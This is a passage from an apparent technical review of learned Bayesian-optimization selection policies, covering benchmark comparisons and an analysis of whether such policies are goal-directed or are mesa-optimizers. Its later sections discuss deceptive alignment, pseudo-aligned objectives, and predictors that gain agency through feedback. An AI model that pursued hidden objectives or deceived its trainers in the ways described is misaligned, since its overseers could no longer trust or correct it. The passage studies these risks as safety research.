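Other researchers have since tested NAP, with mixed results. *None To Optima in Few Shots* (Li, Cho and Liu, 2025) compared it with several methods on seven drug-discovery problems, where the aim was to find molecules that a computer predicts will bind strongly to a protein. Each molecule was described by 26 numbers, and the methods had to find a good one within 20 or 40 experiments. NAP did only about as well as a much smaller selection network trained by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because of the high dimension and the instability of a transformer policy in such short runs. They point out that in the original antibody test, NAP took more than 200 experiments to pull ahead.

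NAP beat both OptFormer and the smaller network on the same six HPO-B search spaces used in the original paper. The smaller network, although also a learned rule, did worse than random search.

ProfBO, Li and colleagues' own method, performed best in both tests. It trains a surrogate on the sequences of experiments that simple learned optimizers run on past tasks, then chooses new experiments with a hand-written acquisition function. Li and colleagues had an interest in that outcome, so this is not a neutral replication. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory with good past data may not need to replace the hand-written function with a learned one.

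Geminiani and Klein report that IQS-BO beat NAP in 84 to 93 percent of paired runs. But they trained NAP on general Gaussian-process draws and tested it on unrelated functions, whereas NAP's designers meant it to learn from tasks similar to the one it would optimize.

### ZeroShotOpt without related tasks

Meindl and colleagues tested ZeroShotOpt on functions from families that were not in its training data. They gave every method 10 random starting points and 40 further experiments. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved. VLSE is another library of test functions. The written rules all use the same type of kernel.

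| Rule | Gaussian-process functions | BBOB and VLSE | HPO-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroShotOpt | 0.647 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| LogEI | 0.629 | 0.878 | 0.900 |
| EI | 0.604 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| Joint entropy search | 0.518 | 0.804 | 0.915 |

ZeroShotOpt leads slightly on the kind of function it was trained on. On BBOB and VLSE it leads LogEI by 0.003, which is within the variation between repetitions. On HPO-B it came eighth of 17 entries, one of which was a version of ZeroShotOpt with further training.

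The table also shows that the result depends on the baseline. On HPO-B, Meindl and colleagues found that ZeroShotOpt did better than Bayesian optimization with the original EI but worse than Bayesian optimization with LogEI.

The strongest case for ZeroShotOpt is that nobody knows in advance which written rule will suit a new problem. Joint entropy search, for example, was the best method on HPO-B but among the worst Bayesian methods on the synthetic functions. Always choosing ZeroShotOpt would avoid the worst results, but so would always choosing LogEI.

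In Geminiani and Klein's study, ZeroShotOpt did worse than IQS-BO, but the conditions were unfavorable to it. The experiments came in pairs, which ZeroShotOpt's code doesn't support, and the runs with 40 starting points reached 100 experiments, twice the length of its training runs. Even a version of IQS-BO trained only on Gaussian-process draws beat ZeroShotOpt in 84 percent of those runs and in 65 percent of the runs with 10 starting points.

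### IQS-BO against current methods

The complete IQS-BO system, which uses no surrogate, also did well against strong baselines. The table gives its win rate on final regret for the ten problems with three quantities, when it starts from 20 results.

| Opponent | IQS-BO, broad training functions | IQS-BO, Gaussian-process draws only |
|---|---|---|
| LogEI with a Gaussian process | 80% | 70% |
| TabPFN-EI | 70% | 52% |

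TabPFN-EI uses a hand-written rule with a learned surrogate, so the tie in the last row also suggests that a good learned surrogate can provide much of the performance gain.

Most of the test problems were familiar textbook functions, and the researchers chose the broad training functions themselves, so the training functions could have resembled the test problems too closely. They checked this on the BBOB functions and on 12 others selected to lie outside both sets of training functions. IQS-BO still had lower average regret than LogEI in 60 to 74 percent of runs. The version trained on Gaussian-process draws performed about as well as LogEI.

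Gaussian-process methods matched or beat IQS-BO on several kinds of problems. They did better on Rosenbrock, a smooth curved valley that suits the usual kernel, and on functions drawn from a Gaussian process. They also did better on an emulated chemical reaction whose best settings lie at a corner of the search space. A search that follows the slope reaches the corner directly, while IQS-BO reaches it only if one of its random candidates falls beyond the boundary and the software moves it back.

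IQS-BO's lead also shrinks as the number of quantities grows. With 20 quantities, its average remaining regret was 0.112, about half of LogEI's 0.222. With 200, IQS-BO averaged 0.229 and LogEI 0.264, but LogEI did better on more of the individual problems. These runs used the rescaled lengthscales that Hvarfner and colleagues proposed, so LogEI had a suitable surrogate.

The network's advantage was greatest with large batches. On seven problems with batches of 50, IQS-BO achieved more than 90 percent of the possible improvement, compared with about 80 percent for LogEI. Geminiani and Klein attribute this to training at the same batch size, which teaches the network to spread out the points it selects.

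### The cost of choosing

The table gives the computing time per experiment, in seconds.

| Test | Learned rule | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| MetaBO, 2 or 3 quantities | 0.02 to 0.03 | EI: 0.004 to 0.005 |
| IQS-BO, 3 quantities | 0.01 | LogEI: 0.12 |
| ZeroShotOpt, 2 quantities | 0.37 | LogEI: 31 |
| ZeroShotOpt, 20 quantities | 5.6 | LogEI: 88 |

MetaBO is slower than EI because it needs the same Gaussian process and adds a network. It is much faster than TAF, which took between 0.4 and 5 seconds per experiment, depending on how much past data it stored.

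The two times for LogEI on small problems differ by a factor of more than 200, even though both teams used BoTorch. The problems and computers differed, but a gap this large suggests that software settings strongly affect speed. A claim that a network is 80 times faster than LogEI therefore holds only for the setup in which it was measured.

Producing ZeroShotOpt's training runs took about 150,000 processor-hours. On problems with five quantities, the network saves about 49 seconds per experiment compared with LogEI in the same test. If a second counts the same on any processor, it has to choose about 11 million experiments to save as much time as producing its data took. Many users sharing a released model could reach that number, but saving time is a poor reason for one laboratory to train its own.

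### Knowledge, judgment or speed

The largest savings come from knowledge of the task family. MetaBO's results show this most clearly. When Volpp and colleagues trained it on functions that shared little more than a limited range of lengthscales, it did about as well as EI or somewhat better, but its lead was much smaller than on the pendulum. Training on related tasks also helped ZeroShotOpt. After further training on runs from HPO-B's training tasks, its score on new ones rose from 0.885 to 0.913, above LogEI, though joint entropy search scored 0.915 without any such training.

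IQS-BO's gain comes from more general knowledge. Training on a broad range of functions prepares it for plateaus and sharp peaks, which a standard Gaussian process models badly. In principle, people could build the same knowledge into a surrogate model and keep a hand-written acquisition rule, as the experiment with ten kernels suggests. The network is faster and doesn't require choosing a kernel for each problem.

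The evidence that learned rules make better decisions from the same knowledge is weaker. NAP beat a similar transformer that used EI, which supports this claim, but IQS-BO's narrow results after training on Gaussian-process draws suggest that EI and UCB are hard to beat when the surrogate is suitable. None of these tests gives a learned rule and a hand-written one exactly the same knowledge of the function.

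Fast selection helps when experiments take seconds, as in some simulations, or when software must choose thousands of them. If a film takes four hours to grow, saving 31 seconds per choice shortens the work by 0.2 percent. A thin-film laboratory with no data on related materials would do well to start with LogEI and a suitable surrogate. If it has a good simulator, or records from dozens of similar materials, a learned rule could let it grow far fewer films, provided the new material resembles the old ones.

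## Whether a learned selection policy is goal-directed

MetaBO learned to find good settings because its training favored choices that led to low regret. Whether such a network pursues a goal depends on what pursuing a goal means for something that only picks experiments. The Scientist AI proposal, which aims to build powerful AI without goals of its own, includes a definition of goal-directedness that is easy to apply to selection rules.

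### The Scientist AI account of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* is its ability to learn and to reason with what it knows. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. The paper argues that people risk losing control of an AI system only if it has all three. The Scientist AI it proposes is meant to have high intelligence, few affordances and no goals.

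The paper illustrates goal-directedness with a classifier. If training only maximizes the log-probability of the correct labels, the classifier has no preference among the classes, but if training counts one class double, the classifier favors that class. By this standard, a Gaussian process has no goal, but expected improvement (EI) does, because it favors high results over low ones. MALIBO's classifier also has a goal, because its training gives better results more weight. A preference can therefore come from how a predictor is trained as well as from an acquisition function.

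The paper gives several reasons why its own predictor should lack goals. The data and the prior determine one correct probability for each query, so a perfectly trained predictor can't select an answer based on the effects that answer would have. Training uses a fixed dataset, so influencing the world can't reduce the loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries.

The paper discusses how agency might still emerge, since real training is never perfect. A system that maximized its long-term accuracy could improve it by making the world more predictable. Some predictions come true because people act on them, and if any of several predictions would come true once made, the system in effect chooses among them. One proposed defense is to ask the system about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no influence. The paper also warns that a user could turn the predictor into an agent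 by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next query.

Bayesian optimization has a feedback loop by design, because each result joins the dataset that determines the next choice. The dataset therefore serves as a memory. A laboratory that uses expected improvement (EI) has a system with a preference, a memory and a way to act before it trains anything.

### What the group says about choosing experiments

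To train the experiment generator in the 2025 proposal, a program would simulate many experiments, each time drawing a theory $\theta$ from those that fit the data and then a result $y$ that the theory predicts. For an experiment $x$, a network would learn to estimate the information gain,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is large when the theories make clearly different predictions. The generator would not always propose the experiment with the highest estimated gain. In the simplest version, an experiment worth two bits would come up twice as often as an experiment worth one.

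As with α-PFN, the score has a known formula and covers only the next experiment. The paper still describes a risk that the system could tamper with its sources of information to raise the gain, and proposes excluding experiments that would do so.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, is more restrictive. It states that the system neither performs experiments nor seeks new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages their predictions and has no drive to find out which is right. The paper also requires the predictor's training signal to be myopic, which rules out standard reinforcement learning and objectives that reward anticipated future performance. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with a generator that looks for informative experiments, unless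 the generator counts as a separate system.

Bengio and colleagues take roughly that route in their July 2026 paper. People, or ordinary code around the predictor, may decide what to investigate, but the code must follow explicit, audited criteria. The paper also allows a learned component that selects tool calls, such as database searches or simulations. Training should reward that component for making the predictions more accurate, and never for its effects on the world. The paper leaves the design of a full agent for later. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the step after building a safety monitor would be to design an agent on the same principles.

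EI could serve as one of those explicit criteria. MetaBO fits less well, because its reward, though explicit, concerns the quality of the result rather than the accuracy of a prediction, and the network's basis for scoring one recipe above another is not explicit.

### The worry, premise by premise

The worry about learned selection policies can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. A written rule has a known objective.
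2. Training replaces it with a policy selected for its results over a whole run.
3. Such a policy acts now for later benefit.
4. Nobody can read from its weights what it pursues.

The conclusion is that opaque, goal-like optimization has returned to a system meant only to predict. The fourth premise is about the network's internal workings and needs different evidence from the other three.

EI and entropy search have known objectives because each score measures a stated quantity, but this is not true of all written rules. FunBO's rule for Gaussian-process functions, for example, measures no stated quantity. The word "returned" in the conclusion is also misleading. Software that uses EI already optimizes toward a goal when it searches thousands of candidates for the one with the highest score, so only the opacity could be new.

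MetaBO, FSAF and NAP learn from the rewards of complete simulated runs, so their training selects for whole-run results. IQS-BO and FIBO instead learn the right answer for one dataset at a time. OptFormer learns to copy an optimizer's choices whether or not they turned out well. RIBBO is a mixed case because it also learns by copying, but from runs labeled with the regret still to come. A laboratory can therefore use a learned rule that wasn't selected for whole-run results.

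It is still uncertain whether policies like MetaBO choose points to evaluate for their later benefit. Training rewards them for doing so. The first point MetaBO evaluates on the Rhino functions looks like such a choice, but it is also the best choice for the immediate result. Much of MetaBO's advantage on other tasks could come from what it learned about the task family in training.

### Planning with a written rule

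Even if MetaBO does plan, planning doesn't require learning. When two experiments remain, a person can write a rule that adds the EI of the next experiment to the best EI that will be available afterward:

$$\mathrm{EI}_2(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x \mid D) + \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{EI}\big(x' \mid D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the data so far and $y$ is the result of running experiment $x$. For each candidate $x$, the software simulates the possible results, updates the surrogate with each one, finds the best final experiment in each case, and averages the values of these experiments.

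Suppose the best film so far scores 1.0 and the laboratory can make two more. A safe recipe will certainly score 1.2. One of four equally likely additives would raise the score to 1.6, and the other three would not improve it. The laboratory can also grow a test film that will score only 0.5 but will show which additive works.

| First experiment | EI | Two-step score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe recipe | 0.20 | 0.30 |
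| Any one additive | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Test film | 0 | 0.60 |

Expected improvement (EI) selects the safe recipe. The two-step rule gives up an immediate improvement and selects the test film, because the information lets the laboratory use the right additive next and gain 0.6. A reader can trace exactly why the rule makes this choice.

Practical versions use approximations because the exact calculation takes so much computing. With 512 candidates and ten possible results for each, the two-step rule requires about 2.6 million EI scores to make one choice, and a three-step rule requires about 13 billion.

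A fixed horizon can also lead a planner to undervalue experiments that reveal nothing themselves but make better ones possible, such as building an instrument. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove that for any fixed number of steps, there is a problem on which a planner that scores actions by the information available within those steps does arbitrarily badly.

In their construction, a planner has to answer a yes-or-no question. A weak measurement is always available, but the number of building steps needed to unlock a perfect one is one more than the planner's horizon. With a two-step horizon, the first building step appears worthless, so the planner keeps using the weak measurement. If that measurement is right 55 percent of the time, reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 136 measurements on average, whereas three building steps and one perfect measurement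 would have settled the question.

Hassoon and Dredze don't show that such chains are common in real science. In ordinary Bayesian optimization, every recipe is available from the start, so the problem doesn't arise in this form. It could arise in a self-driving laboratory that also decides when to calibrate instruments or develop new tests. People can read a hand-coded planner's horizon from its code, but a learned policy's horizon depends on its discount factor, its training budgets and how well it learned. Measuring that horizon takes experiments.

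### Aiming and planning are separate

Whether a rule is written or learned and whether it looks more than one step ahead are independent questions.

| | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written | EI: average improvement from the next experiment | Hand-written lookahead: average improvement over the remaining experiments |
| Learned | IQS-BO: probability that a candidate is the best in its set | MetaBO: training rewards low regret over the whole run |

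Each of the four rules has an objective. IQS-BO replaces EI's formula with a network but adds no reward for planning. Hand-written lookahead does add planning to EI, and the software can print the plan, which is to grow the test film and then use whichever additive the result indicates.

In the additive example, an ideal IQS-BO would try one of the four additives, because each has a 25 percent chance of being the best candidate, while the safe recipe and the test film have no chance. A perfectly trained policy with MetaBO's reward would choose the test film, since that gives the lowest total regret. The written lookahead rule would make the same choice, but the MetaBO policy would output only a score for each candidate. MetaBO therefore differs from the other entries in the table in that nobody can follow any planning it does.

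### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. The measure compares a prediction that assumes the system pursues a given objective with some level of competence against one that assumes it chooses at random.

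Let $U$ be the objective, also called a utility function. For a single choice among $n$ options, the first prediction gives option $d$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d']}}$$

where $\beta$ is the level of competence. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes nearly certain. Among all ways of behaving that achieve a given average utility, this is the most random, so it assumes as little else as possible. The measure is the average advantage of this prediction over a random guess, at the value of $\beta$ that predicts best:

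$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The average is over the system's actual choices. For a series of choices, the measure adds up the terms.

The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right and knows which side the cheese is on. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is −0.50. A random guess gets −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

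Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because $\beta$ adjusts. A system scores zero for any objective it can't influence. But a mouse that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69 as well, because its behavior is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that is negative when the system does worse than chance.

The table shows the signed version for the first choice in the additive example, assuming the best possible second choice. There are six options, so the maximum is $\log 6 = 1.79$.

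| Rule | First choice | Toward the next improvement | Toward picking the best candidate | Toward total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EI | Safe recipe | 1.79 | −1.10 | −0.18 |
| Ideal IQS-BO | One additive | 0.04 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| Hand-written lookahead | Test film | −1.79 | −1.10 | 1.79 |
| Perfectly trained MetaBO | Test film | −1.79 | −1.10 | 1.79 |

Each rule scores highest on the objective it was built for. IQS-BO scores only 0.41 on its own objective because the four additives are tied, so even knowing the correct objective isn't enough to predict which one it will pick. EI scores as high on its own objective as the planners do on theirs. Hand-written lookahead and MetaBO have identical rows because the measure depends only on behavior, not on whether a formula or a network produces it. The measure can distinguish a rule that favors the next result from one that favors the whole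 run, which bears directly on the third premise.

### The objection that any behavior fits some goal

A standard objection to such measures is that any behavior perfectly fits some utility function. Suppose a faulty program always grows its next film at 718 °C. A utility function that rewards running the furnace at 718 °C predicts every choice, so the program would appear perfectly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness toward its own actions.

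They avoid it by letting the investigator measure goal-directedness toward outcomes only, not actions. For a selection policy, the outcomes could be the measured results. The faulty program would then score high only if 718 °C also happened to give good results. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as another possible solution.

A test that leaves out the actions can miss some goals in Bayesian optimization. Suppose training left a policy with a bias toward low furnace temperatures. Temperature is part of the recipe, which is the action, so a test based on film quality could miss the bias. To detect it, an auditor would have to suspect it and include one of its consequences, such as electricity use, among the outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the system has none.

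A policy's goal-directedness score also depends on how difficult the task is. In a small simulated world with 40 squares, extending the goal from one square to several lowered the best policy's score, because many other policies would also have reached the goal. The same should apply to a tuning benchmark on which most settings are nearly as good as the best. Low regret there would be weak evidence that a policy is goal-directed.

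The measure requires running various policies in the environment, which is easy when the environment is a synthetic function. Calculating the expected utility of each choice over a long run is harder and again requires planning. A score also applies only to the test conditions. A policy could appear to aim at low regret on its training functions but not on unfamiliar ones.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require a particular objective. They compare how likely a policy is to arise as a near-optimal policy for a randomly drawn reward with how likely it is to arise as a policy drawn at random. A second version compares policies for sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations, with policies for ordinary rewards. Xu and Rivera expect policies for sparse rewards to be more far-sighted, because these policies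 must work toward something several steps away. They estimate the ratio of the two likelihoods by training a classifier to tell the two groups of policies apart.

A similar classifier could help show whether selection policies look ahead. It would try to distinguish the choices of networks trained with MetaBO's usual discount factor from those of networks trained with a factor of zero. If it failed on new functions, the long-term reward probably made little difference to the choices. If it succeeded, researchers would still need to check that the difference came from planning, since changing the discount factor can also change how well a network trains.

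### What the policy can act on

A high goal-directedness score doesn't by itself make a policy dangerous. MetaBO can only choose a point in the search space, such as a furnace temperature between 500 and 900 °C. The network's inputs contain no information about the people in the laboratory or its own training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that agents this narrow might be safe to operate if their limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough.

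Proposing a recipe can still cause harm if the recipe releases a toxic gas and a robot carries it out without review. Neither MetaBO nor expected improvement (EI) accounts for this danger unless someone includes it in the objective or the search space. Removing hazardous recipes from the candidate list protects the laboratory equally well under both rules. An engineer can calculate how good a hazardous recipe's prediction would have to be for EI to choose it, but would have to find MetaBO's threshold by trial.

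If MetaBO has a goal, it should also be limited to the current run. Each training run starts with a new function, and the policy earns no reward for anything that happens after the run ends. The weights are fixed before the policy is used in a laboratory, so the effects of its real experiments can't reinforce any behavior.

That would change if the laboratory kept retraining the policy on its own results. Suppose one recipe leaves a residue in the furnace that improves the next few films. A simulator that treats each experiment as independent omits this effect, so a policy trained only there would not learn to favor the recipe for its residue. Retraining with whole-run rewards from the real furnace could teach the policy to prepare the furnace for later films, although nobody intended it to do more than choose recipes. Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of feedback when training their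 predictor because the feedback would favor predictors for their effects on the world.

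## Whether learned optimizers are mesa-optimizers

A goal-directedness score depends only on a policy's choices, but whether a network is a *mesa-optimizer* also depends on how it makes them. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition.

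Good results alone don't show that a system is an optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. The search took place earlier, when somebody compared possible designs.

The *base objective* is the standard by which training selects a model. For MetaBO, it is low regret over the whole run. The *mesa-objective* is the standard that the trained model applies in its own search, if it runs one. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which results from training, so the two can differ.

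Suppose training rewards a program for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. A program that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things earn the same reward. If the doors in a new maze are blue, only the first program still finds them. Hubinger and colleagues call the second program *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective matches the base objective in training but not elsewhere. Making the two objectives match is the *inner alignment problem*.

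### Three claims about a learned optimizer

Calling a network a "learned optimizer" can mean any of three things:

- Its task is optimization.
- It runs a search internally.
- It has an objective of its own, which ranks experiments or their results and which nobody wrote.

MetaBO, NAP, OptFormer and IQS-BO were all designed for the task of optimization, but that doesn't settle the other two claims. On the Rhino-2 functions, the result at 0.2 reveals the location of the peak, so a two-line program that evaluates the function at 0.2 and then at that result plus 1 finds the optimum every time without comparing any options.

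Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, meta-optimization, for systems whose task is optimization, and they state that such learned optimizers are not their subject. But they considered some meta-learning research the closest existing work to producing mesa-optimizers. Networks in that research adapted to very different tasks without changing their weights, which suggested that the networks contained a learning procedure of their own.

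A network can also search internally without having an objective about experiments. It might search for the curve that best fits the data, much as ordinary software searches for the best lengthscale. That objective, a good fit, doesn't favor one film over another.

### Where each system searches

| System | What the network outputs | What searches over experiments |
|---|---|---|
| MetaBO | A score for one candidate at a time | Ordinary software, which finds the highest score |
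| NAP | A score for each candidate on a list | Ordinary software, which takes the highest score |
| IQS-BO | A score for each of 512 candidates | Ordinary software, which draws the candidates and takes the highest score |
| OptFormer, copy only | The next experiment, one setting at a time | Nothing outside the network |
| OptFormer with expected improvement | 100 proposals and predicted results | Ordinary software, which takes the proposal with the highest expected improvement |

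MetaBO's network never compares two experiments. During training, software scores a coarse grid over the whole space, searches from the best points for higher scores, and adds the peaks it finds to the candidates. The network also can't simulate later experiments in any detail, because it has no access to the surrogate's predictions at other locations.

The IQS-BO network of Geminiani and Klein also scores each candidate on its own. The candidates are compared in a separate step, where a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities and a line of code picks the largest.

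NAP also leaves the comparison of scores to software, but its transformer must infer the function's possible shape from raw data. Before scoring anything, it could fit a model internally or weigh several possible functions. It is also far larger than MetaBO's network, which gives it more capacity to do so.

The plain OptFormer copy is the best candidate for an internal search over experiments, because no outside software chooses its experiments. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system trained to predict people might learn to optimize, since people often optimize and predicting them may require a similar process. By the same reasoning, a network trained to predict Vizier's choices might learn to search roughly as Vizier does. It might instead learn shortcuts that usually give a similar answer. OptFormer copied Vizier less exactly than it copied the simpler algorithms, which fits either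 explanation.

A system can have a learned objective without containing a mesa-optimizer. MetaBO's network and the software that maximizes its score together meet the definition of an optimizer. The search is hand-written, but the objective is the network's learned score, and nobody specified what that score should measure. If the score favors something other than low regret on unfamiliar tasks, the software will still maximize the score.

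Hubinger and colleagues discuss this arrangement as a possible safeguard, because having people write the search reduces the pressure for training to produce another one inside the network. They add that training the objective to make accurate predictions avoids some sources of misalignment, because a false prediction then counts as an error even when it leads to a good choice. IQS-BO has this protection because its loss compares each score with a correct answer, whereas MetaBO's training rewards any scores that lead to good runs.

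They also give a simple model of when internal search is worth learning. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits and must divide them among $N$ tasks that need completely different policies. Building an internal search that contributes $x$ bits to every task costs $f(x)$ bits of training. Each task then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

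Suppose $P = 1000$ bits and a search that supplies 5 bits per task uses 300 of them. With 10 tasks, learned shortcuts alone supply 100 bits per task, while combining them with the search supplies 75. With 1,000 tasks, the shortcuts alone supply 1 bit per task and the combination supplies 5.7. The combination supplies more bits per task when there are more than 60 tasks.

Networks such as IQS-BO and NAP train on far more functions than that. But the tasks in a family usually share structure, so they don't require completely different policies. On Rhino-2, adding 1 to the first result works for every function. The outside software also searches over candidates without any training, which reduces the benefit of learning to search.

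The most serious possibility in the 2019 paper is *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer does well in training only as a means to some other objective. A mesa-optimizer would need a model of its own training to do this, and MetaBO's inputs contain no information it could use to build one.

### Transformers that learn to fit a model

There is good evidence that some transformers run an optimization internally. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed how to construct one layer of a simplified transformer so that it carries out a step of gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model by adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest. The study also found this construction in trained networks.

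von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the idea to networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. For a sequence $s_1, s_2, \dots$, they proposed that the network fits a simple model, $s_{t+1} \approx \Phi s_t$, by reducing its error on the items so far:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi\, s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

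For the sequence 1, 2, 4, one gradient step of size 0.2 from $\Phi = 0$ gives $\Phi = 0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so the model predicts $2 \times 4 = 8$. A simplified attention layer gets the same answer without storing $\Phi$. It multiplies the current item, 4, by each earlier item, 1 and 2, to get the weights 4 and 8. It then applies these weights to the items that came next, 2 and 4, and scales the sum by 0.2, which gives $0.2 \times (4 \times 2 + 8 \times 4) = 8$.

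For this to work, the network has to store each item together with the one before it. Von Oswald and colleagues trained standard transformers and found that the first layer had learned to do this. A linear readout of the first layer's output at the current item could recover the previous item almost perfectly.

Later work limits how far the result extends. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a simplified transformer learns this one-step method when the data meet a particular condition, but that in general the trained network does not perform ordinary gradient descent on the same error. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes deep transformers as spreading the inference over many layers and adapting it to the data. Its theory does not cover softmax attention, which most transformers use.

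The internal objective in these studies is prediction error. NAP trains partly on prediction, so it may well contain a similar procedure. That procedure would search for a good model of the function, which is the role of a surrogate. Finding it would support the claim that NAP searches internally, but not the claim that NAP has its own objective for choosing experiments.

### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

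Research on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, gives stronger evidence of a search over actions. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning algorithm. They found an internal plan that predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a puzzle, the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed a box.

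Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds the plan. It keeps several grids of numbers that match the squares of the puzzle. A high value on one grid means that a box on that square will go right, on another that it will go down, and so on. The plan develops in three ways:

1. Short path segments appear next to the boxes and the targets.
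2. The segments grow one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a segment and erase it.
3. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers tested this account by changing the network. When they erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path grids, the solve rate fell by 41 percent. Erasing the 37 grids that don't store paths reduced it by only about 10 percent. When they edited the grids for box movements, the network switched to the action they had chosen 86 percent of the time. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 puzzles, but it solved a 40-by-40 one when they made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

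Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that goal-directed mesa-optimizers exist. They also found a small gap between the training objective and the network's own. Training penalized every move, but the strength of a path in the network doesn't depend on its length. The network usually takes short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this gap to make the network take the longer of two routes.

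The evidence for search is strong, but the objective is harder to locate. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, which looks like a represented objective, but the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search and isn't represented as a value anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, so cases like this remain open to argument.

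Sokoban also favors internal planning more than most Bayesian optimization does. The Sokoban network carries memory from move to move and runs nine layers of computation in sequence before each move. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a bad experiment uses up one run and leaves every recipe available. The planner in the Sokoban network shows that reward alone can produce one, but it is weak evidence that MetaBO contains one.

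### Looking inside a learned acquisition function

Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on a learned acquisition function. In an appendix on interpreting MetaBO's search strategies, Volpp and colleagues plot the network's scores and choices but don't examine its internal computation. Yao and colleagues list MetaBO, FSAF and NAP as less interpretable than acquisition functions with explicit formulas.

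Among the closest studies, *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and Metz, 2020) examined networks that had learned to adjust the weights of other models. It found that these networks used familiar techniques, including momentum, which keeps an adjustment moving in its recent direction, and limits on unusually large steps. These techniques are rules for updating weights, and a network can follow them without comparing alternative plans. The networks' task was optimization, but the mechanisms found don't amount to a search guided by an internal objective.

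Two studies examine TabPFN, the surrogate in TabPFN-EI. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found that when the network was given data generated by formulas such as $z = ab + c$, the intermediate product $ab$ could be read from its middle layers, which suggests that it computes the answer in stages. This doesn't show that the network uses the product, and the formulas were much simpler than real data. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) went further by testing which components cause particular computations. It describes itself as the first causal analysis of the internals of a neural network for tabular data.

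Settling whether an optimizer searches internally requires changing the network's intermediate values, as in the Sokoban work. Changing its inputs, as Debnath and Roy Choudhury did, isn't enough.

### A peak in the wrong place

Suppose a policy has learned the Rhino-2 strategy perfectly, so it infers $h$ from its first result and then evaluates the function at $h$. Suppose also that at deployment the peak is at $h + 0.05$.

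After a first result of −0.25, the policy tests 0.75, but the peak is now at 0.80. The peak's width parameter is 0.01, so 0.75 is five widths away, where the peak adds less than 0.00001 to the result. The laboratory measures about −1.0 instead of the 1.0 that this strategy always found in training.

One explanation for the miss is that the policy favors high results but has a wrong belief about where to find them. Another is that it has the wrong goal of running an experiment at the location the bump indicates, whatever the result. Both explanations predict the same two experiments on every training function and on the shifted one, so the miss isn't evidence for one over the other.

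With a hand-written rule, it is clear whether a mistake comes from a wrong belief or a wrong goal. Suppose a laboratory used expected improvement with a surrogate that encoded the original Rhino-2 formula. It would make the same mistake, but anyone could see that the acquisition function correctly rewards only improvement and that the error came from the surrogate, which predicted 1.0 at 0.75.

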